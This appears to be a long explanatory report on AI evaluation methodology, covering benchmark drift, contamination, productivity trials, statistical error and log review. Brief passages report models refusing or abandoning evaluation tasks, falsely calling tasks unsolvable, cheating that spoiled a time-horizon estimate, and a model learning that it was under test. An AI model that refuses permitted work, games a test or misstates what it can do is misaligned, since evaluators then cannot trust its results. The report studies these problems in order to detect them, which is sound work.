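Closing a loophole changes the test, so a model's scores from before and after the fix are not directly comparable. Other changes happen without anyone deciding to alter the test, such as a button moving on a website, a software package getting a new version, or benchmark answers ending up in training data. A score can then rise or fall even though the model is no better or worse at the skill being tested.

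### A benchmark connected to the internet

OSWorld tests whether a model can use a computer for simple jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document. The model gets an instruction and a simulated Linux computer with internet access, and a program then checks the machine's final state. Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark's 361 tasks and found that about 10% rely on live data from the internet.

One task is to find the cheapest New York hotel on TripAdvisor for two adults next weekend. The grader looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site could make the task unsolvable. If all the live-data tasks broke, the overall score of a model that had solved 70% of each kind of task would drop to 63%.

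A test can also become easier over time if agents have internet access. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the material agents can find online keeps growing, so results from the same test run a year apart can't be compared directly. For example, someone may have published a guide to the task between the two runs.

OSWorld's developers also revised most of the benchmark's instructions and grading functions in July 2025, and they have since changed about another 10% of the instructions. If a tenth of a benchmark's tasks are impossible and a model solves 60% of the rest, it scores 54%. A perfect repair would raise its score to 60% without any improvement in the model.

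The July release was named OSWorld-Verified, but people still call the benchmark OSWorld, so two scores under that name may come from different tasks. The best scores have risen from under 10% to almost 70%. Epoch AI attributes much of this rise to real progress but finds differences between reported scores hard to interpret. The OSWorld team avoided this confusion with OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 much longer tasks and which Epoch AI lists as a separate benchmark.

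### Packages, graders and simulated users

A coding task may install its software from the internet at the start of each run. Unless the task specifies exact versions, the agent gets the newest ones. If a package's developers have renamed a function since the last test, an agent that learned the old name will get an error and may use up part of its budget working out why. The reference solution may fail as well, so running it before each test is an easy way to check for such changes.

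Evaluators also replace the language models they use for grading. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, upgraded its graders in August, scores rose slightly. The company attributed the rise to more robust grading.

A better grader can lower some scores and raise others. In the earlier example of an imperfect grader, models with true success rates of 20% and 60% scored 26% and 58%. If a new grader accepts 97% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones, the scores become 22% and 59%. The weaker model seems to have got worse and the stronger one slightly better. An evaluator can measure the effect of changing graders by having both mark the same saved answers.

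Saved answers don't help when the evaluator replaces a simulated customer, because a different customer would have led to a different conversation. The effect can be large on a measure such as pass^5, which requires the agent to succeed in all five attempts at a task. If the old customer misreads its instructions in 20% of conversations and the new one in 5%, the score of an agent that fails only in those conversations rises from 33% to 77%.

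### When a better model gets a lower score

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one Intelligence Index, and a model's score can change when the index is revised. In July 2026, *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, but the same model scores 47 on version 4.3 of the index. The newer GPT-6 Astra scores 53 on version 4.3, six points higher than Sol. Comparing Astra's 53 with Sol's earlier 59 would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's best model had got worse.

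Claude Opus 5's score also dropped, from 63 on version 4.1.1 to 51 on version 4.3. Between those versions, Artificial Analysis (2026) made the index harder. It removed GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark that no longer separated the best models, and gave more weight to private test sets. Version 4.3 then added a newer Terminal-Bench and a test of workflow automation. If an evaluator replaces a benchmark on which a model scores 95% with one on which it scores 35%, and the benchmark has a tenth of the weight, the model's index score falls by six points.

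GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each lost 12 points. Subtracting 12 from every old score, which would take Claude Opus 4.8 from 56 in July to 44 now, may be about right for models near the top. A weak model that never did well on the removed benchmark would probably lose less.

### Two readings for Claude Opus 4.5

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new software, and the estimate rose to 320 minutes. The old tasks on the new software had given 270 minutes. These figures suggest that the new software lowered the estimate by 7% and the larger task set raised it by 19%, though some of each change is noise.

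The 31-minute difference is small compared with the uncertainty. The interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes on the old tasks and from 170 to 729 on the new ones. It narrowed mainly because the new tasks include 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest, so the top of the scale still depends largely on judgement.

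Other models moved further, and in different directions:

| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so no single conversion factor would turn the old estimates into the new ones, and progress looked faster. The doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131, which means the time horizon grows 6.9-fold in a year instead of 4.6-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The two trends also use somewhat different sets of models, and 131 days lies just inside the old estimate's uncertainty interval, so the change is weak evidence that progress was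 faster than METR had thought.

### When test answers enter the training data

Contamination through training raises a score even though the test stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues say that test sets from prominent benchmarks often leak into training data, directly or as close paraphrases. A company can also train on tasks that resemble the test. The model may learn something real about that type of task, but its higher score then poorly predicts how it will do on other work.

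If a model can recite a benchmark's answers, as OpenAI found for some problems in SWE-bench Verified, it has seen them. That doesn't reveal how many points the exposure was worth. To estimate this, an evaluator can compare the model's score on old tasks with its score on fresh ones, written after its training ended. Fresh tasks may simply be harder, so the evaluator also needs an older model that was trained before either set appeared. With invented numbers:

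| | Old tasks | Fresh tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model, which may have seen the old tasks | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Older model, which saw neither set | 50% | 42% | 8 points |

The older model's gap suggests that the fresh tasks are about eight points harder, which leaves 12 points that contamination might explain. This calculation assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which may be wrong if the models have different strengths. With 100 tasks in each set, the standard error of the 12-point estimate could be as large as nine points, so the evaluator would need several hundred tasks to be confident.

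An alternative is to rewrite the old tasks. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* suggests that recognising the connection between the old and new versions should be harder than solving the task. Irregular admits that this is difficult to check, since the tasks that models find hard are sometimes surprising. Changing the names and numbers in a mathematics problem, for example, may not hide a solution method that the model has memorised.

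### METR's first trial with developers

Studies of how much AI helps people depend on who takes part and what work they bring. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, reported a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 software developers. They had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects in the study, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial went as follows:

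1. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. There were 246 tasks, averaging two hours.
3. The developers did the work, usually while recording their screens, and submitted the code for the project's normal review.
4. They reported how long each task had taken, including any changes after the review.

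When developers could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They had defined the tasks before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, so writing longer code or splitting one job into several could not by itself make AI look productive. Becker and colleagues criticise earlier studies for using measures that can be inflated in these ways.

The effect is the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without it, minus one. It was +19%, with an interval from +2% to +39%, so a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 with it. The developers had forecast that AI would save 24% of their time, and after the study they still thought it had saved 20%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

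Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might not hold for other settings or later models. METR started a second trial in August 2025 to see whether the effect had changed.

### Developers who would not work without AI

The second trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

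METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because AI had become too useful to give up. More developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people.

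Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, an average saving of 25%. If the developer withholds 20 of the 30 tasks on which AI helps most from a trial, the measured saving will be only about 16%. The comparison is fair for the tasks that entered the trial, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's work.

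Some developers also failed to finish tasks that they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This is a worse problem because it undermines the randomisation. If people abandon the hardest tasks only when they can't use AI, the remaining tasks without AI are easier, and AI looks less helpful than it is. Time had also become harder to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran.

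METR believes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. In the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial, which serves as the baseline, says he withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. If others did the same, this baseline may also have underestimated how useful AI was.

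The condition without AI can also change over time. In the first trial, developers barred from using AI tools could still use search engines, some of which rely on AI. As search engines improve, a control group under the same rules gets more help, and the measured benefit of AI tools shrinks.

METR decided to redesign the study, but all the options it is considering have drawbacks. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more developers to follow the rules. Giving everyone a fixed task would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but it would lose the realism that set the first trial apart. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but more people would probably refuse to take part, and the study would be worse at detecting an effect. METR also plans to use questionnaires and records of AI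 use. Questionnaire answers need to be treated with care, because developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster.

### Guards against change

Evaluators have several ways to keep a test stable or keep its answers private:

| Guard | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Gives every agent the same saved copy of a website or dataset | Searches, forms and logins may not work, and the copy becomes dated |
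| Pinned software | Fixes the exact version of each package | Old versions may disappear or no longer resemble what people use |
| Private tasks | Keeps questions and answers off the web | Outsiders can't check them for errors |
| Regular replacement | Gives each task less time to leak | New tasks may be easier or harder |
| Canary string | Marks benchmark files so that developers can leave them out of training data | Developers have to look for it, and copies may lack it |
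| Version number | Shows which test produced a score | Scores from different versions are still not comparable |
| Rerunning older models | Measures how much a new version changes scores | It costs money, and some models are no longer available |

A *canary string* is a unique line of text that a benchmark's creators put in its files. If a model can reproduce the string, it probably trained on a file that contained it. But a model that can't reproduce it may still have trained on a page where someone had pasted the questions without the string.

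An evaluator has to send its private tasks to the service that runs the model, so the tasks stay private only if that service protects them. For models with public weights, METR therefore looks for a provider that keeps no data from its private tasks. This leaves fewer providers to choose from, and METR also needs one that runs the model correctly.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests three-part version numbers such as 1.0.0. The first number changes with a significant redesign, the second with additions or adjustments, and the third with bug fixes. It also recommends recording the identifier of the exact code that produced a result. Scores can still change a lot when the first number stays the same. Claude Opus 5 scored 12 points lower on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index than on version 4.1.1.

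### A frozen test or a renewed one?

Keeping a test unchanged lets people compare this year's model with last year's, but the longer the test is in use, the more likely its answers are to leak. Its software also goes out of date, and the best models may come close to full marks. Renewing the tasks avoids these problems but makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Many developers have renewed their tests. Kapoor and colleagues list SWE-bench, ARC-AGI, τ-bench, Terminal-Bench and METR's time horizon as tests that got successors within two years.

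Running the old and new versions side by side for a while makes switching less disruptive. The evaluator tests several models, both weak and strong, on each version and publishes both sets of scores. METR's table would have been misleading if it had included only Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimate rose 11%, because GPT-4's estimates fell. An evaluator can also keep a small private set of tasks unchanged to follow the trend and replace the rest regularly. The private set has to be large enough to give a usable score by itself, and it will eventually become too easy.

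In tests for dangerous capabilities, broken websites and packages are a greater worry than leaked questions because they lower the score and so understate what the model can do. Leaked questions matter more in tests of safeguards, because a model trained on the test's harmful requests may refuse those and still comply with new ones. Using new requests is therefore more important in these tests than keeping scores comparable over time.

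## How much of a score depends on chance or on the statistical model?

A second run rarely gives exactly the same score, even with the same tasks, software and model. A different set of equally good tasks would also change the score, which is easy to overlook because evaluators usually have only one set. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the variation between repeated answers to one task *prediction noise* and the variation between tasks *data noise*.

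Suppose model A always solves 40 of 50 tasks and always fails the other ten, while model B has an 80% chance of solving each task. A scores exactly 80% in every run, while B's score varies by several points between runs. But if the evaluator wrote 50 new tasks of the same kind, A's score would vary as much as B's, because the new set might contain seven or 14 tasks that A can't do instead of ten.

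Most agents get consistent results on some tasks and mixed results on others. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the model GLM-5.1 passed 15 of 32 scenarios in all five identical runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16. METR found a similar pattern for GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

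### The margin of error

If a model attempts n independent tasks once each and solves a share p of them, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the score. At 80% accuracy, that is about 3.5 percentage points with 500 tasks and about 11 with 50. Halving the interval takes four times as many tasks. The formula covers both kinds of noise together, so it gives the same result for models A and B.

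Repeated answers reduce only the prediction noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the squared standard error into two parts:

SE² = (V + W/K)/n.

V is how much the chance of success varies from task to task, W is the average variation between answers to the same task, and K is the number of answers per task. In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which makes V 1/12 and W 1/6. The standard errors are then:

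| Tasks | Answers per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | unlimited | 2.9 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |

The second and fourth rows use the same number of answers, but new tasks help more than repeated answers to the same tasks. An evaluator who treats four answers to each of 100 tasks as 400 independent results will report 2.5 points when the right figure is 3.5.

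Another mistake is to run a benchmark several times and report the spread of the scores as the whole uncertainty. GLM-5.1's scores over five runs of *AgentLens* had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point index, but every run used the same 32 scenarios, so this figure doesn't show how the model would do on 32 others. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for basing its confidence intervals only on prediction noise, which is the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks.

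Repeats are still worth running, because a single run can mislead even about the tasks in the benchmark. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of an unchanged agent will differ about one time in 20 by more than four points, which is larger than many published improvements.

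### Why answers vary at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different answers at temperature zero, even though the model always picks the most probable next token. This is partly because computers store numbers with limited precision, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

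Many engineers blamed the thousands of calculations that a graphics processor runs in parallel, since these might finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that this is mostly wrong. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor gave identical results each time. What changes is the number of requests that the server processes together, called the *batch size*:

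1. The server groups incoming requests into batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. To stay fast, the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes.
3. A different split changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.
4. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the tiny difference can change which one comes first, and everything after it may differ too.

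The company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, where Feynman's birthplace came up, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten software took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the engineers had not optimized it much.

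An evaluator who uses a commercial service can't make this repair, because other customers' traffic affects the batch size. Identical answers also wouldn't remove the data noise. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to steady the scores, because it can make the data noise worse. In the example where the chances of success run evenly from 0 to 100%, temperature zero rounds each chance to 0 or 100%, whichever is nearer, at least for true-or-false questions that the model answers in one token. V then rises from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions can't reduce it. If the chances run from a third to 100% instead, the average score also rises, from 67% to 75%, so the evaluator has measured a differently configured model.

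### Related tasks count for less

The usual formula for the standard error assumes that the tasks are independent. Questions about the same passage of text are not independent, because a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller calculated standard errors for DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, and the correct figure was three times the one given by the usual formula.

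Survey statisticians express the loss as a *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of related tasks in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives roughly the equivalent number of independent tasks. With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.74, a hundred tasks are equivalent to about 13 independent ones.

That value of ρ comes from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), which tested a small mathematics model on school problems generated from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

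The effect is much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects give about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. Correcting for this is hard because two projects are too few to estimate well how much projects differ. Resampling whole projects, a standard correction, gave nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value only 53% of the time. Intervals widened using a ρ estimated from ten earlier leaderboard submissions contained it about as often as they should.

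### Comparing models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can compare them task by task. This is more precise than comparing their total scores because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both models' scores, so its effect on the difference between them largely cancels out.

Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 tasks and model B solves 420. If the evaluator has only the totals, the four-point gap has a standard error of 2.4 points and could easily be chance. Suppose the evaluator also has the task-level results, and A alone solved 30 tasks, B alone solved 50, and the models had the same result on the other 420. Comparing the models task by task reduces the standard error of the gap to 1.8 points, which makes the gap statistically significant. The size of the reduction depends on how often the models agree. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of language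 models and found that, with one answer per question, this paired standard error is usually close to that of a single model's score, as it is here.

Repeating each problem helps more in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed much of the data noise. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. If two models each solve about half of them, their scores must differ by about 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and many answers per problem.

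Leaderboards create a further problem because they compare many models at once. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) analysed six models on 1,497 exam questions. If all six were equally good and an evaluator tested each of the 15 possible pairs at the usual 5% level, the evaluator would find 0.75 false differences on average. Mandujano Reyes concludes that a claim about ranking has to account for both the pairing of results on the same questions and the number of comparisons.

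### Small samples

With few tasks, the usual interval can be absurd. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that it shrinks to nothing when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, and can extend past 100%. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual interval for large samples.) They recommend the *Wilson interval* for a single score on independent tasks. With z = 1.96, its limits are

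(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

| Result | Usual 95% interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 8 of 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 40 of 50 | 69% to 91% | 67% to 89% |

The first row matters most for safety, because a model that fails all ten attempts at a cyberattack could still have a true success rate above one in four.

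For related tasks or paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible success rates and update it with the results. The starting range can influence the answer when data are scarce, so they use one that treats every success rate as equally likely. Miller recommends the usual interval for evaluations with many questions. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 tasks, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, a modest error that grows with fewer tasks.

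### These tasks or tasks like them?

The kinds of noise that the interval should include depend on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the given questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider set of similar questions they represent. The two estimates are usually similar, but the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it includes data noise. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark even when there is no good evidence that they differ on the wider set.

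NIST demonstrates one way to estimate generalized accuracy, a *generalized linear mixed model*, but leaves the choice of method to the evaluator. A simple version builds on the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty:

1. The evaluator treats each language model's ability as a fixed number and each question's difficulty as a random draw from a bell curve. The word "mixed" refers to this combination.
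2. A computer finds the abilities and the width of the bell curve that best fit all the language models' answers together.
3. The evaluator averages each language model's chance of success over the whole bell curve, including difficulties that no question in the benchmark happens to have.

For example, suppose a language model's ability is 2 units above the average question difficulty, and the bell curve of difficulties has a standard deviation of 2. The model has an 88% chance of answering a question of average difficulty correctly, but its generalized accuracy is only about 78%, because it loses more on the hard questions than it gains on the easy ones.

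NIST tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). It gave about the same accuracies as simple averaging, with narrower uncertainty intervals. It also separated the variation between a model's answers to the same question from the variation between questions. For example, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one on reading tables and one on judging logical arguments. Compared with the logic test, their answers to the same question were more consistent on the table test, but their accuracy varied more between questions. An evaluator with a larger budget should therefore favour adding new questions to the table test and collecting repeated answers on the logic test.

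The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. But they can't confirm from the data that the questions represent the wider set, because nobody drew the questions from that set at random. If a benchmark leaves out a type of question, the fitted model will leave it out too.

### METR's curve

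METR's time horizons depend more heavily on a statistical model, because the headline number is a point on a fitted curve. METR (2026) describes the method. About 230 tasks each have a length t, the time a skilled person needs. A model attempts each task several times, and METR assumes that its chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t)).

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the h and β that make the observed results most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is about 1.2 hours if h is 12 hours and β is 0.6.

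To calculate the interval, METR repeatedly resamples the task families, the tasks within them and the attempts, and refits the curve each time. This accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but it assumes that the curve's shape and the task lengths are correct.

The curve METR fits to estimate time horizons predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR demonstrated the effect by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to nine even though the assumed results were better than the real ones, which suggests that the curve doesn't fit the data.

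The mistake METR corrected on 3 March 2026 also flattened the curves. The software subtracted a penalty of β² from the quantity it maximised, which pulled every slope towards zero. A flatter curve raises the 50% time horizon of strong models, which pass most of the tasks, and lowers that of weak models. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

Several other choices are open to argument. METR tested how much they change the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6, which was 12 hours after the correction:

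| Change | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Same slope for every model | down to a little over 8 hours |
| Private tasks only | down 40%, to 7.2 hours |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | down 10–15% (recent models) |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | down perhaps 25–40%, very uncertain |

Using the same slope for every model gave the best predictions of results on unseen task families, which is a good reason to take the lower figure seriously. The 40% drop came almost entirely from a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Errors in task lengths matter because METR's estimates are rough, with only about 80% falling within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks rated longest probably got that rating partly because someone overestimated their length.

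Most of these alternatives give estimates within METR's published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in both directions. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. But nearly all the alternatives lower the estimate for the best models, so the errors may not cancel out.

### "At least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview

In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are at least 16 hours long, and none is longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval is well beyond the longest task.

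A rough calculation shows that five tasks are too few to reliably distinguish a time horizon of 16 hours from one of 55 hours. With a slope of 0.6, a model with the shorter horizon would succeed on 41% of 30-hour tasks, and one with the longer horizon on 59%. The success rate on five tasks has a standard error of about 22 points, which is larger than the 18-point gap between the two. Shorter tasks also affect the estimate, but only through the assumption that success keeps falling along the same curve.

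METR now warns that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Two separate problems are cheating, which prevented a robust estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, and changes to the task set, which can change a model's time horizon even when the method stays the same.

### What to publish with an estimate

An evaluator should state whether the score describes only the tasks tested or is meant to apply to a wider set, and give the number of tasks, groups of related tasks and answers per task. Publishing the result of every attempt lets other people compare models task by task, correct for related tasks or fit a different curve. According to Executive Gov, NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalising beyond a benchmark's intended scope.

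When the main score comes from a fitted curve, the evaluator should fit several reasonable curves and publish the range of results. A fair way to choose between the curves is to leave out one family of tasks at a time and check how well each curve predicts the results on it, as long as the evaluator doesn't favor the curve that gives the preferred answer. This method can't test predictions for tasks longer than any in the set. When the score depends on such predictions, reporting a lower bound is more honest than reporting a single figure, and the evaluator can narrow the range only by adding longer tasks.

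A curve fitted to one kind of work may not apply to another. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. If price roughly indicates how long a job takes, the success rate on this benchmark doesn't fall as jobs get longer, so a time horizon has no clear meaning there.

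## How do evaluators check a test before, during and after a run?

A confidence interval covers chance variation between tasks and answers. It does not cover a missing tool, a wrong answer key or a model that refused a third of the tasks, so evaluators have to look for such faults separately. In order, the checks are:

1. State the claim that the test is meant to support.
2. Write down the analysis in advance.
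3. Confirm that a reference solution passes each task and that an agent which does nothing fails.
4. Run a small pilot and read its logs.
5. During the full run, save complete logs, the model version, the provider, the code version and the settings.
6. Read failures and successes, then search the remaining logs automatically.
7. Compare the score with published results.
8. Fix any faults and rerun everything they affected.

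Most of these steps appear in at least one of three documents from 2026. NIST published its draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued guidance in July. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by the UK's AISI, CAISI and other evaluators, came out between the two.

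### Before the run

Evaluators can test whether a model solves at least half of a given set of 100 hacking tasks with its safeguards off and 50 million tokens per attempt, but "this model is good at hacking" is too vague to test. The International Network asks evaluators to decide why they are testing, define what they want to measure, and list what the definition leaves out.

*Preregistration* means committing to an analysis before collecting the data. In the Network's version, evaluators write, review and approve both the experiments and a draft of the results report before they start setting up the model. By drafting an empty results table, they can spot unresolved questions early, such as where to record refusals. The plan should specify the number of attempts, how to handle refusals, cheating and crashes, and when to repeat a run.

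METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on one such rule. If three defensible analyses each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, an evaluator who runs all three and reports the most striking result has a 14% chance of a false alarm. No plan anticipates every fault, so an evaluator who has to change the plan should also report the original analysis.

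The evaluator then runs each task's reference solution in the real harness, with the memory and time limits that the agent will have. If the solution fails, the task, the grader or the environment is broken. The evaluator also runs an agent that does nothing, which should fail every task. Neither check appears in the Network's guidance, which doesn't cover building tests, or in the paper by Dubois and colleagues. The do-nothing check would have exposed the 38% of τ-Bench Airline tasks that such an agent passes. In some tasks the right outcome is to change nothing, as when a customer asks for a forbidden refund. For these tasks, the grader can also require the agent to tell the customer that the request isn't allowed.

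A faulty task can still pass both checks. In the SWE-bench Verified problem that required a function called `get_annotation`, the original fix passes because it uses that name, and an empty fix fails because it doesn't, as expected. To find such faults, the evaluator also needs a few correct solutions written differently and a few plausible wrong ones.

A pilot run shows whether the software works, the logs are complete and the scores are roughly as expected. The Network recommends alternating between small debugging runs and larger ones until the setup seems sound. A fault that affects 30% of runs has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in ten pilot runs, but a fault that affects 1% has only a 10% chance. The pilot tasks should not come from the set reserved for the final score.

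### During the run

The International Network asks evaluators to keep the full logs of the tested model and of any language model that grades it. The record needs to include the prompts, the scoring settings, and the details that identify the model and the code. Evaluators should label each log with its purpose so that a debugging run doesn't end up in the final results.

An unrecorded setting can spoil a comparison without anyone noticing. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators had run it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify either setting, and CAISI learned of the difference only by reading logs that the others had published.

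The logs have to include what the tools returned as well as what the model wrote. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. Researchers noticed this only later.

According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), NIST's draft also asks evaluators to document the reasoning effort and temperature settings, and gives 500,000 weighted tokens as an example of a fixed budget. Equal budgets help in comparing models, but this one looks far too small for a worst-case estimate, because AISI's cyber agents were still improving with extra tokens well beyond 10 million.

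### Reading failures and successes

A random sample of logs shows how common a problem is, while a targeted sample is more likely to include rare problems. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that hit a limit, runs with tool errors, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. It is also a warning sign when an agent solves hard tasks but fails easy ones. To cover more runs, evaluators can read only the beginning and end of some logs, but they need to read a few in full.

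Staff at the UK AI Security Institute began their review of 6,390 cybersecurity logs by reading failed runs on ten tasks. They found hard refusals and soft refusals, in which a model gave up partway.

The institute found the worst problem by counting the messages in each log. Most logs had between 100 and 800 messages, but about 30% of one model's logs had around 800. In those, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The institute concluded that it could not tell whether the model could solve tasks it had never attempted. No successful run had fewer than two messages from the model, which was some reassurance that the successes did not come from lucky guesses or a broken grader.

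A keyword search then found a standard refusal phrase in 30% of that model's logs and 10% of another's. Warnings about the provider's usage policy appeared in 31% of the second model's logs. Finally, a language model checked individual messages in a smaller sample. Three older models used 20% to 60% of their messages to say that the task was unsolvable, ask for information or give the user instructions.

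This last check found almost no refusals by the second model, although the keyword search had found them in 10% of its logs. The two results are compatible because the keyword search counted every log that contained the phrase at least once, while the language model's results gave the share of messages that were refusals. The smaller sample may also have missed the tasks that the second model refused.

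The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once. The review couldn't determine how many more tasks the models would have solved without the refusals and other faults, because that would have required new runs with the faults fixed. The institute advises evaluators to be sceptical of their own results, to look for positive evidence that the test measured what they intended, and to check the results by more than one method.

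### Four principles for log analysis

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for this kind of work:

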